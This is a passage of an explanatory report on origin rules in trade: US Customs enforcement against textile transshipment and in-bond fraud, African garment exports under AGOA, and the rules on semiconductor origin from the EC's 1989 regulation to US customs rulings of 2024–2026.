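GAO's first complaint was that Customs took too long to approve reports on factory visits. Customs rules gave teams and their managers five weeks to complete a report, but approval took 2.3 months on average. Officers usually entered closed factories and proven offenders into the computer at once, but they generally waited for the approved report before entering high-risk factories, which made up 37 percent of the entries from visits. Shipments from these factories kept arriving during the wait, and shops would have sold most of the goods by the time port officers asked importers to return them.

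The second was a gap in the control of goods in transit. Under the in-bond system, a carrier could move foreign goods from one American port to another, or across the country for export, before anyone charged duty on them or counted them against a quota. The carrier posted a bond, which it could forfeit if the goods went astray. A smuggler could land Chinese clothes in Los Angeles, declare that they were going to Mexico, hand in papers at the border town of Laredo and sell the clothes in the United States. This fraud did not need a false label, because the clothes officially never entered the country.

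Customs had few ways of noticing. Most of the ports that GAO surveyed did not track these shipments after they left, and 70 percent had never used the computer reports that listed overdue ones. Officials at New York and Newark estimated that they inspected less than 2 percent of them. Mexican export papers were little help because they were easy to forge. In August 2003, prosecutors charged the head of the customs office in Nuevo Laredo with selling false ones for $12,000 each. California Apparel News reported that one smuggling ring brought in more than 7,000 containers of clothing worth over $600 million this way. FreightWaves' *In-Bond Scam in Los Angeles Roils U.S. Customs* gives an earlier count, apparently of the same scheme, of 5,000 containers and $63 million in unpaid duty.

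The penalties were also too small to be much of a deterrent. Carriers' bonds were generally $25,000 to $50,000 a year. Customs could not collect more than the bond, even if a carrier diverted $1 million worth of clothes, and could then reduce the fine to as little as $500. In one case a company transshipped $600,000 worth of jeans, its officials pleaded guilty, and it paid $53,000 in civil penalties. Prosecutors in the Los Angeles area had handled fewer than ten textile cases in ten years, and two large civil cases elsewhere took seven and ten years.

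Customs officials thought that refusing entry to shipments deterred importers better than fines did, because shops could not sell summer clothes in autumn. But refusal worked only on the shipments they stopped, and many inspectors moved from trade to security work after the attacks of September 2001.

Customs adopted the first recommendation in July 2005. Teams then had to submit a draft within five days, and officers entered all suspect factories into the computer as soon as the draft arrived. Changes to the in-bond system took longer. Yager (2009) told Congress in *Observations on U.S. Government Efforts to Address Textile Transshipment* that customs had improved its tracking but that GAO had found important weaknesses again in 2007. Customs had drafted rules to shorten transit times and make importers report changes of destination, but was still reviewing them in August 2008.

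### How much got through

Customs had no reliable estimate of the total fraud and had never systematically tried to make one. SGB Media's *Smuggled Clothing Mostly From China Costs Us Millions* quotes an official named Leonard as saying, "We know there's a lot of fraud, but we don't know how much".

The inspection results can't show how common false labels were. Teams chose factories that already looked suspicious, so the 46 percent with serious problems is a poor guide to the average factory. The number of shipments refused at ports is also a poor measure of fraud. It fell from 402 in 2000 to 308 in 2001, then rose to 455, and the rise could reflect more fraud or better information. A random sample of shipments, each traced back to its factory, would have given an estimate, but port officers already had trouble keeping up with the suspicious ones.

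This record therefore cannot show what share of "Thai" or "Vietnamese" clothing was really Chinese, whether the inspections reduced that share, or whether false labels moved more clothing around the quotas than real factories in new countries did. GAO pointed out that, as a result, customs could not judge whether it was inspecting enough.

### Permission to inspect abroad

American officers could enter foreign factories only because exporting governments had agreed to the visits in their quota agreements with the United States. The enforcement clauses of those agreements became part of the Agreement on Textiles and Clothing. The quotas also gave Washington a way to apply pressure. In 1996 the textile committee decided that it could ban all the goods of a factory that refused a visit. Hong Kong then began to let American officers observe its inspections, though it did not let them read company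 books.

Customs tried to send a team to Canada, which it considered high risk, but could not persuade the Canadian government to allow it. Officials in El Salvador said that their customs law did not let them demand production records from factories. The United States dealt with this problem in its 2003 trade agreement with Singapore by requiring Singapore to pass a law giving its officials the necessary powers.

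When the quotas ended on 1 January 2005, so did the clauses that allowed most of the visits. American teams could still inspect factories in countries with free-trade agreements or trade preferences, and in Vietnam, which was outside the WTO and kept its quotas. Hong Kong had a separate memorandum on customs cooperation. Taiwan, Macau and Bangladesh, which customs also considered high risk, had no such memorandum, so the United States needed new agreements to keep visiting factories there.

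Some reasons for false labels remained after 2005. American duties on some clothes were as high as 33 percent, while the same clothes from a free-trade partner could enter duty-free. When China joined the WTO, it also agreed that other members could limit its textile exports again if those exports disrupted a market (Congressional Research Service, *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China*, 2005). The United States used this provision, so some Chinese clothes still had quotas after the right to inspect in several neighbouring places had lapsed.

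Customs kept visiting factories where it could, and in the 2007 financial year it went to 671 in 15 countries, 57 percent more than the year before, according to GAO. In 2008 it announced that it had identified more than 1,000 containers of Chinese clothing that had entered under other countries' names in 2006 and 2007. Textile World's *Customs Finds Illegal Chinese Apparel Shipments* (2008) reported that the containers held over 4 million dozen garments, which customs said it would charge to China's quotas. That was more than twenty times the 2 million garments in the 1996 case.

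## Asian-owned garment factories in Africa, 2000–2008

In May 2000 the US Congress passed the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which let clothing from approved countries south of the Sahara enter the United States without quotas or duties. Asian companies opened factories there, mostly to sew Asian cloth, and African clothing exports to the United States rose from $730 million in 2000 to $1.76 billion in 2004. Sewing Chinese cloth into shirts in Kenya was legal, but putting Kenyan labels on shirts made in China was still fraud. Trade statistics do not separate the two, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was clothing sewn in Africa.

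### The rule on cloth

Under the American origin rule of 1996, a shirt sewn in Lesotho counted as a product of Lesotho, wherever its cloth was woven. But to enter duty-free, clothing from a poor country usually also had to meet a rule on its inputs. Most American preference programmes required the yarn, the cloth and the sewing all to come from the beneficiary countries or the United States. The European Union generally required two of these three steps. Edwards and Lawrence (2016), in *AGOA Rules*, call some of these preferences a sham, because weaving needs capital and technology that most very poor countries lack.

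To qualify under the African Growth and Opportunity Act, clothing from South Africa and Mauritius had to be made from American or African yarn and cloth. Countries with an average income below $1,500 in 1998 could use yarn and cloth from anywhere, as long as the sewing took place in Africa. Congress later extended this exemption to Botswana and Namibia, which had been too rich to qualify, and to Mauritius for a year from October 2004. It had meant the exemption to be temporary but renewed it in 2004 and 2007. It also capped clothing made from foreign cloth at a small share of American imports, but African exporters did not reach the cap.

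Each government had to set up export visas and checks against false claims of origin before its clothing qualified. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) and Generalized System of Preferences* (2014) finalized the interim regulations that customs had published in October 2000.

American duties on clothing averaged about 17 percent. Edwards and Lawrence use a simple model to explain why avoiding those duties could make up for much larger differences in the cost of sewing. In an invented example, a pair of jeans costs $10 to make in China, $6 for the cloth and $4 for the sewing. With the duty, it costs $11.70 in the United States, leaving out freight. A factory in Lesotho that buys the same cloth for $6 pays no duty, so it can spend $5.70 on sewing, 42.5 percent more than the Chinese factory, and still match the price.

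If t is the duty rate and s is cloth's share of the Chinese factory's cost, the African factory can compete as long as its sewing costs no more than 1 + t/(1 − s) times China's. This limit rises with cloth's share. With a duty of about 17 percent and cloth at three-quarters of the cost, the African factory could spend up to 68 percent more on sewing than the Chinese one. The Act therefore gave the most help to simple clothes that needed a lot of cloth and little sewing.

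A South African factory had to buy African or American cloth to qualify for duty-free entry. If that cloth cost 20 percent more than Asian cloth, the factory would have $4.50 left for sewing the same jeans. If it cost 30 percent more, the factory would have only $3.90 left, less than the Chinese factory spends on sewing. The South African firm would then do better to buy Asian cloth and pay the duty.

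Quotas on Chinese exports added to the advantage. If the Chinese exporter also had to buy a quota licence for $1, the factory in Lesotho could spend at least another dollar on sewing. A licence cost the same for cheap trousers as for expensive ones in the same category, so it gave African factories the largest proportional advantage in cheap clothes.

### The factories and their owners

Five countries with the cloth exemption accounted for most of the growth. The figures are from Edwards and Lawrence.

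| Country | Clothing exports to the United States in 2000, $ million | In 2004, $ million | Average change per year, 2004–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 140 | 456 | −7% |
| Madagascar | 110 | 323 | −4% |
| Kenya | 43 | 270 | −3% |
| Swaziland | 32 | 179 | −9% |
| Namibia | 0 | 79 | −94% |

Quota hopping in Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa, began before the Act. Taiwanese garment manufacturers had moved there from South Africa in the 1980s to avoid the sanctions against apartheid. They sold to Europe, which for a time let Lesotho use foreign cloth. When that concession ended in the mid-1990s, exports to Europe fell sharply, and the factories turned to the United States, where Lesotho had spare quota.

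The Act brought many more factories. UNCTAD lists the largest foreign-owned clothing and shoe plants in Lesotho in 2002. Of the 28 that made clothing, 24 belonged to Taiwanese companies, which employed about 30,600 of the 33,300 workers. Fifteen of the 28 had opened since the start of 2000.

Most of these plants made basic T-shirts and jeans in very large runs. Their Asian head offices found the orders, designed the clothes and sent the cloth, and the American retailer Gap bought almost 40 percent of the output. Wages came to about $50 million in 2004, or 11 cents for every dollar of exports. *The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports* (Rotunno, Vézina and Wang, 2013) cites a survey in which Taiwanese clothing firms in Lesotho got 93 percent of their materials through their Asian networks, with China as the main supplier.

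Kenya's industry was similar. Other studies that Rotunno and colleagues cite found that Asians owned about 80 percent of the 34 garment plants in Kenya's export processing zone, and that local components made up only 3 percent of the value of the exports. All 23 Kenyan clothing makers in one survey imported their cloth from parent companies in China, Pakistan, Hong Kong, Taiwan or Sri Lanka.

Madagascar's garment factories had more varied owners. By 2002 the industry employed 80,000 people. Mauritian companies accounted for 40 percent of the jobs, East Asian ones for 30 percent, companies from the Gulf and South Asia for 20 percent, and French and local owners for the rest. The Mauritians had come in the late 1990s because workers at home were scarce and increasingly expensive, so American quotas on China do not explain how this industry began.

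Companies could move this kind of factory easily. UNCTAD quotes a producer in South Africa who called his plant a caravan and said that "we could pack it up and unpack it wherever we needed to put it".

### Tracing Chinese clothes through Africa

Rotunno and colleagues suspected that many African exports were Chinese garments that needed only a little more work when they arrived in Africa. They call this transhipment, by which they mean legal routing with some assembly added, though their data would also include goods with false labels. They asked whether an African country that bought more Chinese clothing of a particular type also sold more of that type to the United States.

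Such a link could have many causes, so they compared cases in which routing goods through Africa was especially profitable with cases in which it was not. Routing should have been most profitable for products on which China had nearly used up its American quota, in countries that were allowed to use foreign cloth. They measured the pressure on China by its quota fill rate for each product in each year, setting it to zero for products without a quota.

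The data covered 1996 to 2008 and contained 140,246 observations, each for one type of clothing, one African country and one year. The calculations allowed for lasting differences between countries in each type of clothing, and for anything that affected all of a country's clothing in a particular year, such as a change in its currency.

The cloth exemption was associated with average increases of about 15 percent in the value and about 20 percent in the quantity of a country's exports of each product. The increase was larger for products where China had used more of its quota. These averages are far smaller than the growth in the main exporters' shipments, mostly because about 95 percent of the observations had no African exports to the United States.

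They then added Chinese exports to Africa. In their main estimates, a 10 percent rise in a country's imports of one type of Chinese clothing was associated with the following changes in its exports of that type to the United States.

| Country's rule on cloth | No American quota on the Chinese product | China's quota completely full |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth from anywhere | +0.1% | +0.8% |
| American or African cloth only | −0.1% | −0.1% |

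Chinese exports predicted African exports only where the cloth rule was loose, and there the relationship was stronger when China's quota was tight. The effect is modest, and the difference made by a tight quota was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Rotunno and colleagues tested the result in several ways. They left out the cases in which neither China nor the African country had exported anything, which reduced the sample to 23,553 observations. They added Hong Kong's re-exports to China's exports, since much Chinese clothing passed through Hong Kong. They also replaced the yearly fill rate with a division between products whose quotas were on average at least 90 percent full and all others. The link held each time, though it was less certain when they looked only at whether any trade took place.

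They then repeated the calculation with clothing from Belgium, France, India, Italy, South Korea and Turkey instead of China, and found no comparable link. This makes it less likely that African countries were simply importing and exporting more of everything. The link was also absent in Mauritius and South Africa, which had long exported clothing. It should have appeared there too if African factories had specialised in the same clothes as China without using any Chinese garments.

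In their last test, Rotunno and colleagues used American data on the materials that go into each kind of garment to estimate how much yarn and cloth each country's exports required. Chinese textile shipments to the main exporters fell well short of this, and countries that needed more materials did not buy more from China. The researchers concluded that the factories had received nearly finished garments.

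This conclusion is weaker than the others, because the missing cloth could have come from other countries. Kenyan factories got some of theirs from Pakistan, Taiwan and Sri Lanka. Edwards and Lawrence, who visited Lesotho, describe factories that cut and sewed imported cloth as well as trimming the finished clothes. If the factories had only done the finishing, they would hardly have needed the more than 50,000 workers they employed.

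### Around half, or less

Rotunno and colleagues also estimated how much each country would have exported if it had faced a strict cloth rule, if China had faced no quotas, or both. The table shows the share of exports each country would have lost in each case.

| Country | Due to the loose cloth rule | Due to China's quotas | Due to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 45% | 38% | 64% |
| Kenya | 30% | 24% | 45% |
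| Madagascar | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Lesotho | 13% | 11% | 23% |
| Mauritius | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| South Africa | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The effects overlap, so the combined share is usually smaller than the sum of the other two.

The paper's abstract estimates that direct transhipment may account for "around half" of the clothing exports of the countries covered by the Act. Among the twelve countries in the full results, only Botswana and Uganda were above half, and both were small exporters. Lesotho, the largest exporter, was at 23 percent. The export-weighted average for all twelve is about 28 percent, or 33 percent without Mauritius and South Africa.

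These percentages estimate the exports that depended on the quotas and the loose cloth rule, whoever did the sewing, so they don't measure transhipment directly either. Jeans cut and sewn in Lesotho by a Taiwanese firm that had come for the spare quota would count as much as jeans that arrived from China needing only buttons. Rotunno and colleagues call the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations. The figures are better evidence of how much trade depended on American policy than of how much clothing was made in China.

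### Whether duties or quotas drove the growth

The duty exemption may have mattered more than the quotas. Edwards and Lawrence review several studies that credit the Act with large increases in African clothing exports. Frazer and Van Biesebroeck estimated an increase of 53 percent, with stronger effects on products that had faced high duties. Portugal-Perez estimated that the cloth exemption raised exports by 96 percent for 22 eligible countries and by 303 percent for the seven that gained most. Edwards and Lawrence themselves estimate that the exemption raised exports by up to 282 percent between 2001 and 2004.

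The timing also suggests that the duties mattered more than the quotas. Lesotho had spare quota throughout the 1990s, but its exports tripled only after the Act removed the duties. The Hong Kong company Carry Wealth, which owned a large factory in Lesotho, prepared for the end of the quotas by moving production to countries with trade preferences, including those covered by the Act. A firm that had come to Africa only to avoid quotas would have had no reason to stay after they ended.

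Both explanations depend on the loose American rule on cloth. The European Union also gave trade preferences to African clothing, but its rule on cloth was strict. According to UNCTAD, American clothing imports from Kenya, Lesotho, Madagascar, Mauritius and South Africa rose by 66 percent between 1999 and 2001, while European clothing imports from the same five countries rose by 6 percent.

Lesotho's trade with South Africa supports the same conclusion. Lesotho's clothing entered South Africa duty-free, while most foreign clothing faced a duty of about 40 percent. This was a much bigger advantage than Lesotho had in the United States, where the duty was 17 percent. Yet less than 1 percent of Lesotho's clothing exports went to South Africa after 1999. To sell there, a factory had to pay South African duties on its imported cloth or buy expensive South African cloth. South African shops also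 placed smaller and more varied orders, which did not suit factories built for long runs.

South Africa and Mauritius are useful comparisons because the Act also freed their clothing from duties and quotas, but under the strict cloth rule. Their combined exports to the United States were $18 million lower in 2004 than in 2000. They differed from the other countries in more than the cloth rule, though. Labour costs were rising in Mauritius, and the South African rand went from almost 14 to the dollar in December 2001 to about 6 in early 2005, which made South African clothes more expensive abroad. But the exchange rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Lesotho's currency was pegged to the rand and its exports kept growing.

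There is also evidence that quotas mattered apart from the duty exemption. The economist Peter Gibbon found that Asian-owned firms in South Africa could sell profitably to the United States even when their clothes did not qualify for the exemption. Edwards and Lawrence found that African exporters concentrated on products in which China had nearly filled its quota. They also found that African factories had specialised in cheap, cloth-heavy clothes before the Act, which fits the theory that quotas had drawn them into those products. After the Act, the factories mostly made more of the same products, and new products contributed only 8 percent of Lesotho's growth.

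Rotunno and colleagues compared products with tight and loose quotas, but their calculations do not include the duty on each product. If the tightest quotas were on the goods with the highest duties, some of the effect they attribute to quotas could come from the duty exemption for African clothes. The end of the quotas in January 2005 provides a better test, because that exemption and the duties on Chinese clothes stayed in place.

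### After the quotas ended

Chinese clothing immediately became much cheaper. In *Testing the theory of trade policy*, Harrigan and Barrows (2009) found that American import prices for Chinese goods in the categories with tight quotas fell by 38 percent in 2005. Prices from other exporters fell less, and prices in categories without tight quotas hardly changed, so a general fall in the cost of making clothes probably doesn't explain the drop. They estimated that the quotas had cost American consumers $63 per household a year.

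Part of the fall came from a change in the clothes China shipped. Under a quota, a Chinese firm earned more from each licence by shipping better and more expensive clothes. Without quotas, it could also profit from cheap ones. Edwards and Lawrence found that Chinese clothes cost on average 1.95 times as much as clothes of the same type from Lesotho in 2004, and 10 percent less a year later. China had moved into the cheap end of the market, where the African factories had specialised.

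The US government soon limited China's shipments again, which the terms of China's entry into the WTO allowed until the end of 2008. Under these limits, shipments could grow by no more than 7.5 percent over the previous year, or 6 percent for wool. American imports of some Chinese products grew by more than 1,000 percent in 2005, and by that November the United States had limits on cotton trousers, knit shirts, underwear and several other products. The two governments then agreed on quotas for 34 products from 2006 to 2008, the Congressional Research Service reports.

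These limits were much looser than the old quotas. The limit on Chinese cotton trousers for 2006 was 19.7 million dozen pairs, about eight times the limit for 1994, and the limits on clothing generally grew by 12.5 percent in 2007 and 15 percent in 2008. The Congressional Research Service expected the agreement to slow the loss of business in other developing countries. American producers accused Chinese firms of avoiding the new limits by sending goods through Indonesia and African countries covered by the Act.

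African exports fell, but they did not collapse everywhere. Between 2004 and 2008, Lesotho's sales to the United States fell by about a quarter, Madagascar's by about 15 percent and Kenya's by about 11 percent, while Namibia's almost disappeared. The poorer countries with the cloth exemption together still exported three times as much in 2008 as in 2000, so Rotunno and colleagues overstate the case by calling the rise ephemeral. Most of the trade lasted at least four years after the old quotas ended, which suggests that the duty exemption was enough to keep many factories in Africa. But the temporary limits on China still protected some African products until the end of 2008, and the financial crisis makes later years hard to compare.

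The falls in exports do not closely match the simulated shares. Rotunno and colleagues attributed 11 percent of Lesotho's exports and 24 percent of Kenya's to the quotas on China, but Lesotho's exports fell by more than that and Kenya's by less. The gap is largest for Mauritius and South Africa, where the simulation gave quotas almost no role but combined exports in 2008 were a third of their 2000 level. The strong rand and rising costs explain some of this. The study may also have missed some of the protection that quotas gave, because it compared products within each country and could not detect any that applied equally to all of a country's clothing.

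None of the African exporters matched Bangladesh, whose clothing exports kept growing fast after the quotas ended. Lesotho's workers earned about as much as Asian garment workers but typically produced half as much as those in East Asia, and their productivity had not improved in ten years. Almost all the managers were foreigners, and buyers dealt with the head offices in Asia. Bangladeshi trainees had left Desh and opened their own factories, but workers in Lesotho had little chance to learn how to find customers or buy cloth.

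Lesotho's garment workers' union estimated that employment fell from 55,000 in 2004 to 44,000 in July 2007. Factories making knitted clothes suffered most. Jeans factories, which had a local source of cloth, did better. The Taiwanese company Nien Hsing had spent more than $100 million on a denim mill in Lesotho, partly because it expected Congress to let the cloth exemption expire in 2004.

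## Rules that decide where a chip was made, 1989 and 2025

Chipmakers also divide their work between countries, and customs officials have had to decide which step determines a chip's country of origin. Once a fab has finished a wafer, workers in another country can cut it into chips, called dies, put each die in a protective package and test it. In the 1960s American companies began sending this work to Southeast Asia, where wages were up to 90 percent lower. By 1978 more than 80 percent of the semiconductors shipped in the United States had passed through overseas assembly and testing plants, according to Yoffie's *Foreign Direct Investment in Semiconductors* (1993), a study based largely on industry data and interviews with managers.

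### The European rule

Until 1989 the European Community applied a general rule from 1968, under which a product came from the country where it last underwent a "substantial process or operation that is economically justified". Officials accepted assembly and testing as substantial. A Japanese company could therefore fly finished dies to Ireland or West Germany, package them there and sell the chips as European.

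The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 288/89* (1989) ended this in February 1989 by assigning an integrated circuit's origin to the country where diffusion took place. Diffusion is the step in which a fab adds small amounts of another element to selected parts of the silicon to form the circuits. The Commission reasoned that diffusion required great precision and a large investment in research, and that it gave the chip all its functions. The Commission considered the later steps too minor to decide origin, even taken together. American officials had reasoned similarly about joining sweater panels in Hong Kong.

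The change made it much more expensive to become a European producer. Yoffie puts the cost of a large assembly plant in 1992 at $125 million to $130 million, four-fifths of it for equipment the owner could move. A modern fab cost $650 million on average, and its owner could recover little of that by selling it.

The European Court of Justice dealt with similar moves in a 1989 judgment, available on the legal database BAILII. It held that simple assembly does not confer origin. It also set out when officials could presume that a firm had moved assembly to another country to avoid trade measures.

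### Japanese memory chips and dumping

The Commission did not mention Japan in its regulation, but Yoffie reports that the industry widely saw it as aimed at Asian "screwdriver" plants, which only assemble imported parts.

By 1989 Japanese companies earned more than 45 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue. American and European rivals accused them of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. In 1986 the US government found that Japanese memory chip makers were dumping, by margins of up to 188 percent. It suspended the cases in return for the companies' promise to charge at least their average cost plus 8 percent profit in the United States and other export markets. Chips made in the United States were exempt from this price floor.

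European producers made their own complaint that December about EPROMs, a type of memory chip. The European Communities were still dealing with the case in a 1991 regulation.

Origin mattered because a dumping duty applies only to goods from the accused country. Suppose Europe charged a 50 percent duty on Japanese memory chips that cost $4 each. Under the old rule, packaging a chip in Europe would have saved $2 of duty. Direct labour for assembly came to no more than about 50 cents a chip even in the United States, so the saving would easily have paid for the move. After February 1989, the same chip counted as Japanese wherever its owner packaged it.

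Most of the Japanese companies were not ready for this. Tech Monitor reported at the time that NEC was the only one making wafers in Europe, at a plant in Scotland. Fujitsu assembled chips in Ireland, and Toshiba and Hitachi did so in West Germany. Tech Monitor expected the companies to conclude that they had to build fabs.

### The fabs that followed

By 1990 Japanese companies had announced ten fabs for Europe, eight of them for memory. American companies were expanding there too.

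| Company | Where it planned or built a fab | Progress | Government support |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | Scotland, then West Germany | Scottish fab already working in 1989 | Less than in Ireland, Italy or Spain |
| Fujitsu | England | Announced April 1989, first chips planned for 1990 | £30 million |
| Hitachi | West Germany | Went ahead | Very limited |
| Toshiba | Europe | Postponed indefinitely | |
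| Intel | Ireland | Announced October 1989, first chips in spring 1993 | Among the largest in Europe |
| Texas Instruments | Italy | Four-year project costing $1.2 billion | Large grants and loans |
| AT&T | Spain | Built | Among the largest in Europe |

Fujitsu announced its plant at Newton Aycliffe, in north-east England, on 12 April 1989, about two months after the Commission's regulation. According to a minister's statement in the UK Parliament's *HC Deb 12 April 1989 vol 150 cc541-2W* (1989), the plant would cost at least £400 million, create more than 1,500 jobs by the end of 1994, and carry out every step from wafer to final test. Tech Monitor reported that Fujitsu intended to start building that month and make memory chips the following year. The plant was four times as large as anyone had forecast.

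In 1995 Fujitsu announced a second fab on the site, citing the strong memory market, with production to start in mid-1997. The market then collapsed. The Register's *Fujitsu formally announces fab closure* (September 1998) reported that the site would close with the loss of about 600 jobs, weeks after Siemens had shut a fab in the same region.

Intel took longer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Intel Picks Ireland for Factory Site* reported that the company would first build computer systems at Leixlip, near Dublin, and add two chip plants later. Tech Monitor reported that Intel then brought forward its first Irish wafer fab, a $300 million project, because demand for its processors was soaring. Eamonn Sinnott, later Intel's general manager in Ireland, recalls in *An Introduction from Eamonn Sinnott* that construction had only just begun in 1991. The fab made its first microprocessor in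 spring 1993, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel’s Irish operations remain on track*. That was three and a half years after the announcement and about two years after construction started.

### Rule, tariff or subsidy

Yoffie concludes that politics, far more than cost, drove the Japanese investments. Managers told him that making chips in Japan was cheaper and easier. Shipping an ordinary packaged chip cost two or three cents, so a memory maker gained almost nothing by being near its customers. Managers most often cited trade friction as their reason for investing, though they also mentioned access to engineers and foreign capital.

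The origin rule was only part of that friction. Japanese companies planned ten fabs for Europe and eleven for the United States, where the attraction was the exemption from the price floor. So the threat of duties could draw factories without a new origin rule. Under the European rule, however, an assembly plant no longer protected its owner. This may help explain why the Japanese typically committed $200 million to $400 million to each European project, while several of their American plants cost less than $100 million and ran at low volume.

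The timing also suggests that the rule alone did not cause Fujitsu's decision. A company rarely plans a £400 million factory in two months, and observers had been guessing at the plant's size before the announcement. Fujitsu may well have expected the rule, but it also knew about the dumping complaints. Toshiba announced a European fab after the rule changed but later dropped it, saying in 1991 that it could not justify the cost of new capacity.

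The dumping cases did not involve American companies, which had been building fabs in Europe since the late 1960s to avoid a 17 percent tariff and to win orders from governments that preferred local suppliers. Intel's move had more to do with the single European market planned for 1992, which many foreign firms feared would shut them out.

Subsidies mainly influenced the choice of country. Spain, Ireland and Italy made the largest offers and attracted AT&T, Intel and Texas Instruments respectively. Intel had other reasons to like Ireland. The Irish Times' *How Intel ended up investing billions in Ireland* reports that a recruitment agency asked about 1,000 Irish chip engineers abroad whether they would come home, and some 80 percent were interested. Japanese companies seem to have cared less about grants. Britain's £30 million covered at most 7.5 percent of Fujitsu's costs, and Hitachi went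 to West Germany with almost no subsidy.

The European Union later relaxed its rule. According to the Trade Hub's database entry *Electronic integrated circuits*, the general test is now a change of tariff heading or semiconductor assembly. Diffusion remains one way to qualify for lower duties under some trade agreements.

### China's notice of April 2025

In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China returned to using the wafer to decide a chip's origin. It had just raised its tariff on American goods to 125 percent, and importers did not know which chips counted as American. Many chips are designed by American companies, fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia. Some observers wondered whether a company could avoid the tariff by assembling chips partly in a third country, according to Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market*.

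On 11 April the China Semiconductor Industry Association, a state-backed trade body, sent its members an urgent notice. According to *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025), a trade news report, the association relied on an existing customs principle that bases origin on a change in the first four digits of the tariff code. Fabrication turns a blank wafer into an integrated circuit, which has a different code, but packaging leaves the code unchanged because bare dies and packaged chips both fall under heading 8542. The association recommended that importers declare the fab's location as the origin, whether or not the chip was packaged.

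This protected American companies that owned no fabs. InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs* gives the example of Qualcomm, which designs its chips in California and buys them from foreign manufacturers. The tariff fell on companies that made wafers in the United States, such as Texas Instruments and Intel, as Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* pointed out. Zhou, Wu and Gu, in the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, also named Analog Devices and Micron. A $1 chip from a Texas fab would cost a Chinese buyer $2.25 even if it had been packaged in Malaysia, while a similar chip from Taiwan would still cost $1.

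The notice therefore penalised companies for making wafers in the United States while President Trump was trying to bring the industry back there. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese fabs were expected to benefit. But the pressure was short-lived, because the two governments agreed in May to cut most of their new tariffs for 90 days. Few companies could have moved any production in that time.

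### How American customs treats chips packaged abroad

American customs officials started from the opposite position. In February 1980 they ruled that packaging a die was a substantial transformation, because the die had no use until someone attached wires to it and sealed it. They cited that ruling for decades, but by 2020 they were treating similar packaging work as minor.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024) presents this as one consistent test, under which a chip comes from the place where it becomes functional. With the technology described in 1980, that happened during assembly. In a modern fab, each die is fully functional before it leaves the wafer. The 2024 letter concerned 3PEAK, which designed chips in China, had foundries in Japan or Taiwan make the wafers, and sent the wafers to China for packaging. Customs ruled that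 the chips were Japanese or Taiwanese, so a 25 percent duty on Chinese goods did not apply.

Customs applied the same reasoning to Korean wafers in *The country of origin of integrated circuits* (2025) and to American ones in *The country of origin of silicon metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistors* (2025), although Chinese plants packaged the chips in both cases. It went further in *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025), which covered AMD processors that combine several dies, some for computing and others for moving data. Customs decided that joining the dies in China, Malaysia or Taiwan did not change their origin.

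Other rulings gave more weight to later work.

| Product and year of ruling | Where the main parts came from | Later work | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3PEAK analog chip, 2024 | Japan or Taiwan | Packaging in China | Japan or Taiwan |
| AMD processor, 2025 | United States or Taiwan | Joining dies in China, Malaysia or Taiwan | United States or Taiwan |
| Analog Devices converter, 2025 | Singapore | Wiring layers and solder bumps in Taiwan, cutting in the Philippines | Taiwan |
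| Dynex power module, 2026 | China | Mounting 36 dies and a circuit board in Britain | United Kingdom |
| Nvidia graphics card, 2022 | Taiwan, according to the importer | Soldering 441 components in China | China |
| Nvidia server rack, 2026 | Taiwan | Fitting 18 computing trays into a rack in Mexico | Taiwan |

The Analog Devices chip described in *The country of origin of an integrated circuit* (2025) left its fab in Singapore without essential wiring. A Taiwanese plant added copper connections and solder bumps, and Customs held that these additions made the circuit work. Under the European rule of 1989, the chip would have counted as made in Singapore because it was doped there.

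The Dynex case, *The country of origin of a IGBT module* (2026), is harder to reconcile with AMD's. In both, a factory joined dies from elsewhere, but only Dynex's dies lost their identity. One difference is that AMD's dies could perform complete computing tasks before they were joined, while Dynex's were simple switches and diodes that needed a particular arrangement and a control board to work as a module. Customs judges each case on all its facts, so a company with a product between the two would need its own ruling.

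A chip can also take a new origin when someone solders it onto a board. In *The country of origin of a graphics card* (2022), the importer argued that an Nvidia card was Taiwanese because its processor gave it its essence. Customs disagreed, because the processor had become part of a new circuit. But in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), Customs found that racks built in Mexico had the same origin as their Taiwanese computing trays. It also ruled that the racks qualified for preferential treatment under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which uses separate tests.

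### One accelerator under each rule

Suppose a fab in Taiwan makes the processor for an AI accelerator, a Korean company makes the high-bandwidth memory, and a plant in Malaysia joins them in one package. None of these rules covers that exact case, so the origins given below are interpretations.

| Rule | Likely origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| European Community, 1989 | Taiwan | Packaging never counts, and the processor does the main work |
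| European Union today | Malaysia | Joining the chips counts as semiconductor assembly |
| China, 2025 | Taiwan | Packaging does not change the four-digit code |
| US customs, 2026 | Taiwan | The processor is functional when it leaves the fab |

The main uncertainty under the 1989 rule and the Chinese notice is whether the chip could count as Korean, because the memory also came out of a wafer fab. Neither text covers a product with wafers from fabs in two countries. The natural reading is that the processor decides the origin, but an official who took "last substantial operation" literally could ask which wafer went through diffusion last, and the answer might vary from batch to batch.

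AMD's ruling is the closest precedent in American customs law, and it suggests that the country of origin would be Taiwan. An importer who wanted it to be Malaysia could argue that an accelerator is useless without its memory and that advanced packaging adds dense wiring, much as the Taiwanese plant added wiring for Analog Devices. The argument might succeed if the processor left Taiwan without connections it needed to work.

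The country of origin could change again if a factory in Vietnam soldered the packaged accelerator onto a board with hundreds of other components. The graphics card ruling suggests that American customs would then treat the board as Vietnamese. Fitting finished boards into a server rack in Mexico would probably not make them Mexican.

### Limits that do not depend on the fab

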